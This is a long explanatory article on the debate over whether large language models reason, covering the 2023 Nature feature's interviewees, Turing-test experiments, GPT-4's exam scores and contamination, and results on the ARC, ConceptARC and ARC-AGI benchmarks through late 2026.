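# Do large language models reason? The researchers in Celeste Biever's 2023 Nature feature and the debate since

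## The 2023 Nature feature and the question it posed

On 27 July 2023 the journal *Nature* published a feature by Celeste Biever, its chief news and features editor, on whether large language models can reason and how anyone could find out. It was titled *ChatGPT broke the Turing test* (2023) online and "The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail" in print. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could pass professional exams and hold a conversation that many people could not tell from a human one. Yet it got at most a third of the answers right in any category of ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that most people find easy. Biever asked ten researchers how to interpret these results. AI systems have since passed such puzzle tests and proved major theorems, and researchers still disagree about how the systems produce their answers.

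A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Given the start of a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece is, adds one, and repeats. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a model of this kind that was then trained further on human feedback. Nobody wrote rules for contract law or long division into it. Whatever GPT-4 can do with either comes mostly from learning to predict text, so researchers who agree about its scores can disagree about how it achieves them.

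In this debate, reasoning mostly means abstract reasoning, which is finding a general rule in a few examples and applying it to a new case. The rival explanation is pattern matching, where a system answers a question by using its resemblance to training material, without working out the rule that makes the answer right. A pupil who remembers that seven eights are fifty-six gives the same answer as one who adds up the eights, and a teacher can tell them apart only by setting a sum that the first pupil has never seen.

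It is hard to test an LLM on questions it has not seen, because its training text may include the test questions or close copies of them. This problem is called contamination. One way around it is to change a question slightly and ask again. A system that answered the original but fails the altered version is brittle, which suggests that it never learned the rule behind the question.

None of the systems in the feature was a reasoning model, meaning an LLM trained to write intermediate text (a chain of thought) before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in 2024, so the 2023 judgements are about an earlier kind of system.

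### Two camps, ten researchers

Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, told Biever that researchers fell broadly into two camps. One saw glimmers of reasoning or understanding behind the models' achievements. The other was much more cautious, and Ullman placed himself in it along with Melanie Mitchell, whose team made ConceptARC. Ullman thought there were very good, smart people on all sides, and attributed the split to a lack of conclusive evidence. He said there was no "Geiger counter" that would beep when pointed at something intelligent. Researchers can observe a model's answers and, with more work, the activity inside the network, but they have to infer what produced the answers.

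| Researcher | Affiliation in 2023 | Position in the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Tomer Ullman | Harvard University | Cautious; wanted evidence of the underlying process |
| Melanie Mitchell | Santa Fe Institute | Doubted that LLMs had people's abstract concepts |
| Brenden Lake | New York University | Saw fluent language without genuine understanding |
| François Chollet | Google | Held that intelligence is adapting to the unfamiliar |
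| Sam Acquaviva | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Saw no sign that GPT-4 reliably grasped the rules of puzzles |
| Sam Bowman | New York University and the AI company Anthropic | Saw a basic capacity to reason, "spotty" but growing with model size |
| Sébastien Bubeck | Microsoft Research | Saw GPT-4 as an early, incomplete general intelligence |
| Nick Ryder | OpenAI | Refused to equate a model's score with a person's |
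| Michael Frank | Stanford University | Expected no single decisive test |
| Rob Wortham | UK Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour | Warned against reading human thought into machines |

These researchers are hard to sort into Ullman's camps. Although Ryder worked for the company that had published GPT-4's exam results, he said that nobody should compare an evaluation of a human with one of an LLM and "derive any amount of equivalence". Bubeck's paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" made a bold claim for GPT-4, but he also told Biever that the model certainly did not think like a person. Mitchell, despite her doubts, found it surprising that GPT-4 had solved any of her puzzles, since nobody had trained it on them.

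The researchers' views did not divide by employer either. Bowman and Bubeck, the two most willing to credit LLMs with reasoning, both worked at companies with a stake in the technology, but so did Chollet, one of the sceptics.

### Why the Turing test was no help

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge holds short typed conversations with a hidden person and a hidden computer, and tries to work out which is which. The Loebner Prize, an annual competition, staged a version of the game until 2019. Wortham, whose society hosted it from 2014, told Biever that LLMs would now stand a good chance of fooling the judges.

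Biever's figures came from an online game that the company AI21 Labs had released that spring. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that more than 1.5 million people played it in a month. Each player chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they had been talking to a person or a bot. Players paired with a bot guessed correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and those paired with a person were right 73% of the time. However, the two minutes allowed only four or five messages a side, none longer than 100 characters.

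Chollet had a more basic complaint, which was that the test is "all about trying to deceive the jury". It rewards developers for teaching a program tricks when they could be building something useful. The AI21 bots are a good illustration. One had instructions to be Maria, a production worker from Rio de Janeiro who makes spelling mistakes, refuses to answer factual questions and is bad at maths. The engineers also delayed the bots' replies to imitate typing. A fair part of their effort, then, went into hiding what the models could do. (It seems to have worked. When the chat turned to spelling, players spotted the bots only 54.7% of the time.)

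Chollet was also confident that he would detect an LLM himself. He would alter a scenario that is common in training data and expect the LLM to answer the familiar version instead. This tests for brittleness within a conversation, and few ordinary players would think of it.

Turing left so many details of his test unspecified that people can't easily agree on what counts as passing. Mitchell told Eisenstein, in *A test of artificial intelligence*, that "really dumb chatbots" had met the criterion decades ago. In 2024 she said in *Beyond Turing*, in Communications of the ACM, that LLMs had not passed and that people had taken the idea too literally. These remarks can both be true if they assume different rules for the test.

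Controlled experiments have since removed most of the doubt that language models can imitate people in conversation. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a test in which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen gave judges five minutes with a person and a model side by side. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had a persona to play, but only 36% when it had none. In Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026), judges had fifteen minutes and picked the later GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. In a Finnish-language test reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges got only 17 of 36 final verdicts right.

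None of this did much to settle whether language models reason. The judges in Jones and Bergen's study took typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person, so a model could do better on the test by seeming less able. Jones told Popular Science, in *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, that the test is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of intelligence, and that something intelligent might fail because it didn't know the right slang.

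### The argument from exams

That left exams, which at least ask for knowledge and problem-solving. The argument that many readers drew from GPT-4's results goes like this:

1. GPT-4 passes demanding exams.
2. People who pass those exams have general ability, which shows up in other tasks too.
3. So GPT-4 has general ability.

Few people dispute that GPT-4 passed exams. OpenAI tested it on around 30, including the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to qualify lawyers. It scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI placed in the top 10% of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. On the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants, GPT-4 reached about the 99th percentile. Its weak results got less attention. It scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, and below the 5th in programming contests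 on the website Codeforces.

The bar exam figure, the most famous of these, now looks too high. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for the percentile in OpenAI's report. The closest match was a conversion chart for the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam, and most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. The same score was at about the 68th percentile among a July group, about the 62nd among first-time candidates, and about the 48th among those who went on to pass.

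GPT-4 did worse on the essays, which should show a lawyer's reasoning, scoring at about the 15th percentile among people who passed. Martínez reproduced its multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded its essays. Those researchers reject the lower ranking, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez seems to be right about the comparison group, since any candidate ranks higher against a group full of people retaking the exam. But a model at the 48th percentile of qualified lawyers has still passed the bar, which is enough for the argument.

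Mitchell accepts that a person who does well in such exams will generally do well in other cognitive tests and has grasped some abstract concepts. But she argues that we can't assume the same of an LLM such as GPT-4, because it works so differently. In a March 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 088*), she explained that exam writers rely on assumptions about candidates, including the obvious one that a candidate has not memorised all of Wikipedia. She thought it was an empirical question whether a model's score predicts the same things as a person's, and she suspected that it does not.

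Contamination is the first reason for suspicion. To check for it, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each question and searched the training data for them. If any string turned up, OpenAI removed the question, rescored the exam and reported the lower of the two results. It found matches for 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the law-school entrance test, and for none on the bar exam. Removing the matches made little difference overall.

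That check may not have been strict enough. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that it would miss a training question with the names and numbers changed. They also had evidence that GPT-4 had memorised problems. It could regularly solve easy Codeforces problems published before 5 September 2021, but none published after 12 September. Its training data ended that month. If GPT-4 had been relying on general programming skill, its results would probably not have dropped so sharply between problems published a week apart.

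Bowman replied that contamination "complicates the claims a little bit" without changing the big picture much. But he also told Eisenstein that good tests have to look unlike anything on the internet, and that even then the results deserve a grain of salt. The bar exam result supports his view that contamination matters little, because outside collaborators ran the test and, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, probably used fresh questions. Fresh questions would not satisfy Chollet, who told Communications of the ACM that GPT-4 had probably seen so many questions resembling the bar exam that it could give reasonable answers with no understanding of the law. The dispute has moved from copied questions to how different a new question must be before a right answer counts as reasoning, which a search for matching strings cannot settle.

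Mitchell's own experiment tested whether ChatGPT's performance was brittle. Christian Terwiesch, a professor at the Wharton business school, had asked ChatGPT to find the bottleneck in an iron ore factory, a question from his operations management exam. He gave the answer an A+, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *ChatGPT Passed an MBA Exam. What's Next?*. Mitchell kept the underlying problem but changed the story. She argued that anyone who could solve the original could solve her version, but ChatGPT failed it.

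The demonstration is neat, but it consists of one question put to one model, GPT-3.5. A reader of AI Snake Oil tried Mitchell's wording on GPT-4 and reported a correct answer every time. Mitchell wrote her version more than a year after GPT-4's main training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorised it. This result gives Bowman's side some support. It also shows how quickly a finding about brittleness can go out of date when it rests on a single example.

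A model can also reach a right answer by a shortcut. Mitchell noted that LLMs hold statistical connections between almost all the words people have ever written, and a quirk of phrasing may give an answer away without the model using the concept. Ryder's position fits with this. He told Biever that OpenAI's scores were a statement of "how the model performs on that task" and not of human-like reasoning. The company's report had used the phrase "human-level performance", which is strictly compatible with what Ryder said, though readers understandably took it to mean more.

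### Language, likeness and the case for many tests

Lake's doubts extended beyond exams. For him, LLMs showed "that you can have very fluent language without genuine understanding". Biever linked this to their learning from text alone. A person connects the word "lemon" with a colour, a weight in the hand and a sour taste, while an LLM learns only how the word is used with other words. This is more an argument about where meaning comes from than a measured result. The version of GPT-4 in OpenAI's report could already take images as input, though an image doesn't convey how a lemon tastes. But Bowman told Eisenstein he saw "glimmers of evidence" that LLMs represent objects and people in a way quite far removed from the words for them. If he is right, LLMs can learn more from text than Lake allowed.

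Wortham warned that we anthropomorphise anything that appears intelligent. He called this a curse, because we have only human models for making sense of behaviour that seems to have a goal. People did this long before LLMs existed: some users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966 that played a psychoanalyst by picking up on keywords, talked to it as though it were human. Interpreting GPT-4's percentile as if a law graduate had earned it is the same mistake. If Wortham is right, resemblance to a person is poor evidence of reasoning, though a machine might still reason in some way that is nothing like ours.

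Frank did not expect any single test to replace Turing's. "There's no Rubicon, no one line," he told Biever. He wanted many tests to measure where each system is strong and where it fails, which would give a profile of the system rather than a yes-or-no answer. But having many tests is not enough. In 2022 a team led by Google researchers assembled about 200 tests under the name BIG-Bench, and Eisenstein reports that one of Google's own models could already beat people on nearly two-thirds of them when the set came out. The tests also have to make shortcuts difficult, for instance by checking the same concept in many different forms, as Mitchell's team did with ConceptARC.

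## What ARC and ConceptARC showed about GPT-4

ConceptARC is an easier variant of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which Chollet published in 2019 along with his definition of intelligence. He told Biever that ARC is meant to test "your ability to adapt to things you have not seen before", which he considers the essence of intelligence.

### Intelligence as learning a lot from a little

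Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to the habit of judging AI by its skill at particular tasks, such as chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. But a developer can "buy" almost any level of skill for a program by building in knowledge or supplying endless training data. Mitchell's complaint about exam scores is similar. Chollet went further and made it into a definition. For him, a system is intelligent to the extent that it gains new skills efficiently from its experience and its priors, meaning whatever it starts out with. Roughly, each task counts towards a system's intelligence in proportion to the expected value of

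(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is high when new situations differ a lot from the ones the system learned from. If two systems score the same on a task, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and practice is more intelligent. By this measure, GPT-4 deserves much less credit for passing the bar exam than a law student does, because it was trained on billions of sentences first.

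An ARC puzzle shows the solver about three pairs of coloured grids, on average. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid and draw the result, choosing its size and the colour of every square. An answer with even one wrong square is incorrect, but solvers get three attempts.

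Chollet made 1,000 of these puzzles by hand and kept 200 secret so that developers could not prepare for them. The puzzles contain no words or learned symbols such as arrows. They require only basic notions of objects, small numbers and simple geometry, which developmental psychologists think people are born with or learn very early.

In 2020 Chollet ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The winning program solved 21% of 100 secret puzzles. It searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations until it found one that fitted the examples. Its developer wrote, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

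People do far better than programs on ARC. Biever's feature gives their score as 80%, while *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) puts it at about 84% for the same study, which Lake co-wrote. In that study, 95 people each tried ten puzzles from a set of 40 in the public part of ARC. People and programs therefore faced different puzzles, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of about 60 points.

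It is less clear what a high score would prove. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that ARC may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet had admitted much of this in 2019, when he said that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predict anything outside ARC, and that programs might find "unintelligent shortcuts".

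### Thirty test grids for every concept

Mitchell's team saw two problems with ARC. Many of the puzzles are hard even for people, so a machine could make progress without raising its score. And a correct answer to one puzzle is weak evidence that the solver has the concept behind it. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (Odouard and Mitchell, 2022) had demonstrated this second problem by testing the runner-up program from the 2020 contest. The program had solved a puzzle whose rule was to move every object to a red boundary, but it solved only one of 12 new puzzles about boundaries.

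ConceptARC therefore has easier puzzles, arranged in groups of variations on a single concept. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "sameness", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 test grids. A shortcut that works on one puzzle is unlikely to work on a whole group.

The sameness group, for example, has one puzzle in which the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape, and another in which the solver keeps only the lines that point the same way. In a third, a grey line divides each grid into two halves, and the solver keeps both halves if they match and only the left one if they differ. A program that always copied the left half would get some of these grids right but would fail the puzzle about shapes.

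The 415 people in the study saw coloured grids on a screen. The public version of GPT-4 accepted only text, so the researchers turned each colour into a number. A row of red, blue, black and blue became [2 1 0 1]. A small made-up grid for the third sameness puzzle would look like this:

```
[2 1 5 2 1]
[0 1 5 0 0]
```

The fives are the grey line. On its left, red and blue sit above black and blue. On its right, red and blue sit above black and black. The halves differ in one square, so the right answer is the left half:

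```
[2 1]
[0 1]
```

People and machines both had three guesses at each test grid. Moskvichev and colleagues reported separate scores for all 16 concepts, of which these are five:

| Concept | People | 2020 contest winner | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 94% | 50% | 33% |
| Order | 83% | 27% | 27% |
| Same and different | 88% | 53% | 17% |
| Extend to boundary | 93% | 77% | 7% |
| Extract objects | 86% | 43% | 3% |
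| Average of all 16 | 91% | 51% | 19% |

People scored between 83% and 97% on every concept, and GPT-4 between 3% and 33%. The contest winner did much better than GPT-4, but its author had built it for puzzles of this kind, and it could do nothing else. GPT-4 still matched the winner on two concepts and beat the runner-up on four.

The team also compared the errors people and machines made. People made careless slips, and some gave up, but their wrong answers were often close enough to show they had understood the idea. One person who had to copy an object into a blue rectangle did so correctly but deleted the original. Another correctly extended a line to the edge of the grid but thickened the object it started from. On the same two test grids, the contest-winning program's answers showed no grasp of copying or extending. The researchers found GPT-4's errors hard to interpret too, but both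 of their examples come from the contest winner, so there is less evidence about GPT-4's mistakes.

The researchers admitted several limits, though these could not account for a gap of 72 points. The set is small, and typically only 8 to 14 people tried each test grid. A few puzzles have more than one reasonable answer, and a solver can complete a few others just by copying the input.

### Whether a low score means a missing ability

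Mitchell told Biever that she didn't think these systems had the same kind of abstract concepts and reasoning abilities as people. Drawing that conclusion from the ConceptARC scores assumes that a system with those abilities would have scored well, and Bowman rejected that assumption. He thought the test was skewed against GPT-4, partly because it was visual. Even if such models were very good at this kind of reasoning, he said, "I don't think you'd really expect this experiment to have worked". Mitchell conceded that her team's comparison of a language-only system with people, who have a highly developed visual system, might not be totally fair.

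In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) checked this by removing the second dimension. They created 1D-ARC, in which every grid is a single row. A typical rule is to move a block three squares along. GPT-4 solved 374 of the 900 puzzles, or 42%. On 50 of the easiest puzzles in the original ARC, it had solved 13, or 26%.

Acquaviva, the cognitive scientist at MIT, thought that 1D-ARC should remove some of the unfairness. He told Biever that GPT-4 had improved, but not by enough to suggest that it was reliably grasping the underlying rule and reasoning about it. He spoke before the paper was final, but its final figures support him. GPT-4 solved 12 of the 50 puzzles that involved moving a block three squares, and a system that had grasped the rule should solve nearly all of them.

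However, the same paper contains the best evidence for Bowman's view. Xu and colleagues made horizontal and vertical versions of three kinds of puzzle. On the filling puzzles, GPT-4 solved 46 of 50 when the objects lay along the rows and 1 of 50 when they ran down the columns, though the rule was the same. In text, the numbers that make up a horizontal bar are next to each other, while those that make up a vertical bar are separated by the rest of each row. GPT-4 seems to have had trouble identifying the separated numbers as one object.

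The researchers then had a separate program find the objects and list them for GPT-4. The gap between rows and columns nearly vanished (48 against 49 on the filling puzzles), and the score on 1D-ARC doubled to 757 of 900, or 84%. GPT-4 also explained the rules better. When it worked from the plain grids, it explained the rule correctly for only 3 of the 13 easy ARC puzzles it solved. With the lists, it did so for 20 of 23.

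This is a large effect, but the lists did more than help GPT-4 perceive the grid. For each puzzle, the program divided the grid into objects in the way it rated best for finding the solution. Mitchell had already objected in *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI* that a person who describes a puzzle in words for a language model has solved a good part of it. Even with the lists, GPT-4 solved fewer than half of the 50 easy ARC puzzles. When the rule was to recolour objects by whether their size was odd or even, it solved 13 of 50, slightly fewer than without the lists.

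So Bowman was right that ConceptARC understated what GPT-4 could do, because GPT-4 failed some puzzles by not finding the objects it had to reason about. But Acquaviva was also right that GPT-4 did not grasp the rules reliably, even when the puzzle was a single row. None of these studies tested people on the grids as lists of numbers, which people might well have found hard too.

When OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, GPT-4V, Mitchell's team could test the objection directly. Mitchell had told Biever that she didn't expect such a version to do much better, and Acquaviva had said he "would be shocked" if it did. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, used 48 of the simplest puzzles they had, which the original study had included only to check that people were paying attention:

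| Solver | Correct on the 48 simplest puzzles |
|---|---|
| People | 95% |
| GPT-4, reading numbers | 65% to 69% |
| GPT-4V, looking at images | 23% to 25% |

Both predictions were correct, and the image version did far worse than the text version. This is weaker evidence about abstract concepts than it appears, because a model that misreads the grid will fail whether or not it can reason. GPT-4V could not consistently turn a picture of a grid into text, so the researchers asked it only to describe its answers in words. The images were supposed to give GPT-4 the advantage that people had, but GPT-4V's vision was too poor for that.

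The same paper shows that the original score depended partly on the prompt. The first study had given GPT-4 a very simple one. With fuller instructions and one solved example, the text version's score on all 480 test grids rose from 19% to 33%, with no change to the model's training. The higher score was still far below people's scores and below the 2020 contest winner's.

### The same dispute in letters

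Letter puzzles don't require vision, and LLMs at first did better than people on them. Lewis gives a simple example in the Santa Fe Institute's *Study* (2025): if ABC goes to ABD, what does IJK go to? Most people answer IJL. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave many such problems to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem. The psychologists concluded that it had learned to reason by analogy without being trained to do so.

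Sceptics suspected that GPT-3 had scored well because it had seen similar puzzles in training. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) tested this by changing the order of the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) did the same more systematically. They moved between 2 and 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the solver the new alphabet each time. In one of their alphabets, B and U swap places, so AUCD becomes AUCE for the same reason that ABCD normally becomes ABCE.

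On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about as well with the strange alphabets as with the ordinary one, but the models did worse, especially with symbols, as one would expect if they depended on familiar material. This pattern was weaker on the harder problems, where both people and models did badly. On the hardest, people scored 26% and GPT-4 20%.

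Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered an earlier version of this work in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count letters to find their positions, and that LLMs are known to be bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the positions, without being told to, and then did about as well as people. This is a good reply to the idea that GPT-4 was only reciting, since it had to work out what the problem required before it could write useful code.

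Lewis and Mitchell replied that the problems do not require counting. To continue AUCD, a solver needs to know which letter follows D in the alphabet shown, but not D's position in it. They had also tested the models on this step, and GPT-4 named the next letter in a shuffled alphabet correctly every time, without code. So trouble with counting can't be the whole explanation, at least for problems that ask for little more than the next letter.

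Trouble with counting is an even less likely explanation for GPT-4's results on another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests. A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid of numbers with one missing, which has to be worked out from the patterns in the rows and columns. GPT-4 beat people on the standard version, where the gap is always at the bottom right, by 81% to 72%. When Lewis and Mitchell put the gap in random places, people scored 77% and GPT-4 fell to 48%, even though it could say where the gap was. Perhaps it did better when the answer came last because an LLM's basic job is to continue a text from its end. Whatever the cause, moving the gap would not confuse someone who understood the patterns. But replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's performance, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it had only memorised similar puzzles.

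In the institute's article, Mitchell said of the models that "if you poke them more, they don't hold up". That was a fair description of GPT-3 and GPT-4, but newer systems have since replaced both of them and GPT-4V. Lewis and Mitchell used simple prompts and left reasoning models for later work. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that reasoning models have since come close to full marks on the original ARC.

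## What higher puzzle scores have shown since 2024

LLMs made almost no progress on ARC for four years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o reached only 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI let outsiders test a preview of o3, the reasoning model that followed o1. It solved 75.7% of 100 private puzzles, and 87.5% when it had 172 times as much computing. Chollet announced the result in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). (ARC Prize is a foundation that he and Mike Knoop started to run contests on his puzzles. It calls the original set ARC-AGI-1.)

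Chollet had been one of the sceptics in Biever's feature, but o3 impressed him. He thinks an ordinary LLM stores many small programs and can retrieve one that suits the question, but can't build a new one when none fits. He wrote that o3 had overcome this limit and was "capable of adapting to tasks it has never encountered before". He suggested, while admitting that this was speculation, that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought for one that describes how to solve the puzzle, while another model evaluates which are promising.

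Mitchell was less impressed, writing that solving the puzzles "by brute-force compute defeats the original purpose", according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*. Chollet denied that brute force explained the result, and most of the score did come from the cheaper run. But even that run used about 335,000 tokens (pieces of text) per puzzle, roughly the length of two or three novels. OpenAI had also trained the model on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Under Chollet's 2019 formula, such training should lower o3's intelligence score.

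Chollet did not think that o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected it to score below 30% on his next set, ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95%. He wrote that AGI would have arrived when nobody could make tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same coloured grids as the first ARC, but its rules take several steps, and people need about five minutes for a puzzle instead of 30 seconds. The best program in that year's contest, which limits computing power, solved 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The first ARC had lasted five years, but within nine months of ARC-AGI-2's release, the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the new test's public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty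 of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation suspected that practice explained part of this. A company can have a model invent millions of ARC-like puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful attempts. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives one piece of evidence that something similar had happened. While working on a grid of numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's colours, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or its colours. This shows that the model's training had included ARC material, but not how much of its score depended on it. The problem is subtler than exam contamination, because a model could have trained on thousands of similar puzzles even if every test puzzle were new.

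### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls or the aim, so the player has to experiment, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and designed them to differ from the public ones.

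The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If people need 10 actions for a level and a model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. This penalises blind trial and error and brings the score closer to measuring intelligence as Chollet defines it.

Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.5%. The harsh scoring doesn't explain these low scores. The foundation stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as people do, and a model that finished every level just within that limit would still score about 4%.

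Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same private games, using two set-ups with different memory. The lower score came from the foundation's standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies and loses its hidden reasoning after every move. The higher score came from the "provider adapter", which uses OpenAI's own memory features to preserve the hidden reasoning and compress the history when it gets long.

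OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's researchers wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that they were puzzled that a model could solve open problems in mathematics but do badly at 2D games. Besides losing its reasoning, Sol was losing the oldest part of its history whenever that history passed 175,000 characters. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) that fixing both raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

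Memory improved Astra's scores more than extra reasoning did. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every level of reasoning effort, including none, and between 17.5% and 62.7% without it.

The foundation defends its standard set-up because the set-up treats every company's model alike, and because the foundation thinks a future AGI should manage with plain notes. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the people who played the games kept their memories between moves, so the adapter seems to give a fairer comparison for testing whether Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. The adapter also gave Astra no hints about the games, unlike some of the software researchers had built around earlier models. One such program raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

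With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes those who gave up. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in their actions even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledged that it had been wrong.

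Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 a game before bonuses. Counting actions doesn't account for what a player learned beforehand, and Astra had far more training than any person has. So although Astra needed less practice than people to learn the games, that doesn't make it more intelligent than they are by Chollet's definition.

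The contest results of 4 December 2026 continued the trend. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with Yi-Chia Chen first at 91.25%. On ARC-AGI-3 the best contest entry scored 72.56%, and the companies' newest models did as follows:

| Model | Plain notes | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
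| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

Contest entries have to run offline on modest hardware, which makes it easier to see what goes into them. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several copies of an open LLM write programs that might turn the first grid in each pair into the second, test them, and pass them to another copy for revision. The 2020 contest winner had to rely on building blocks its author wrote by hand. Frieder credits the result to many design choices rather than any single one, so some of the ingenuity behind the score is human.

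### Why Chollet's foundation doesn't call this AGI

Chollet's view of these systems has varied. In 2024 he credited o3 with adapting to novelty. In a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he said that large-scale pretraining (the initial training on text) had "plateaued on true generalization". The ARC-AGI-3 paper, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, is more critical of reasoning models than his o3 post was. It describes them as still tied to task-specific training, and able to automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and a way to check answers exactly. The team argued that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way.

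The foundation called Astra a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalization, in a post that Chollet reviewed. It still declined to call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The foundation had already said at the launch, before Astra's result, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

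Even so, the foundation's next target fits poorly with Chollet's 2024 criterion. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with genuinely new ideas, which many ordinary people would also find hard. By Chollet's criterion, AGI is close if the foundation can no longer find short tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The foundation has not yet published any new tasks of that kind.

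### Right answers and the rules behind them

These results are all scores, which don't show what rule the solver used. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, the score on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. A solver can have either without the other. Mitchell and her colleagues applied this distinction to the newer models by going back to ConceptARC, on which GPT-4 had scored 19% in 2023.

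In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, last revised October 2026), Beger, Yi and colleagues tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 test grids. They gave the models each puzzle as numbers in one run and as an image in another, sometimes letting them write and run Python code. The models had one guess at each answer and also had to state the rule. The team compared the results with unpublished answers from the people in the 2023 study, whose first guesses were right 73% of the time.

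| Solver | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

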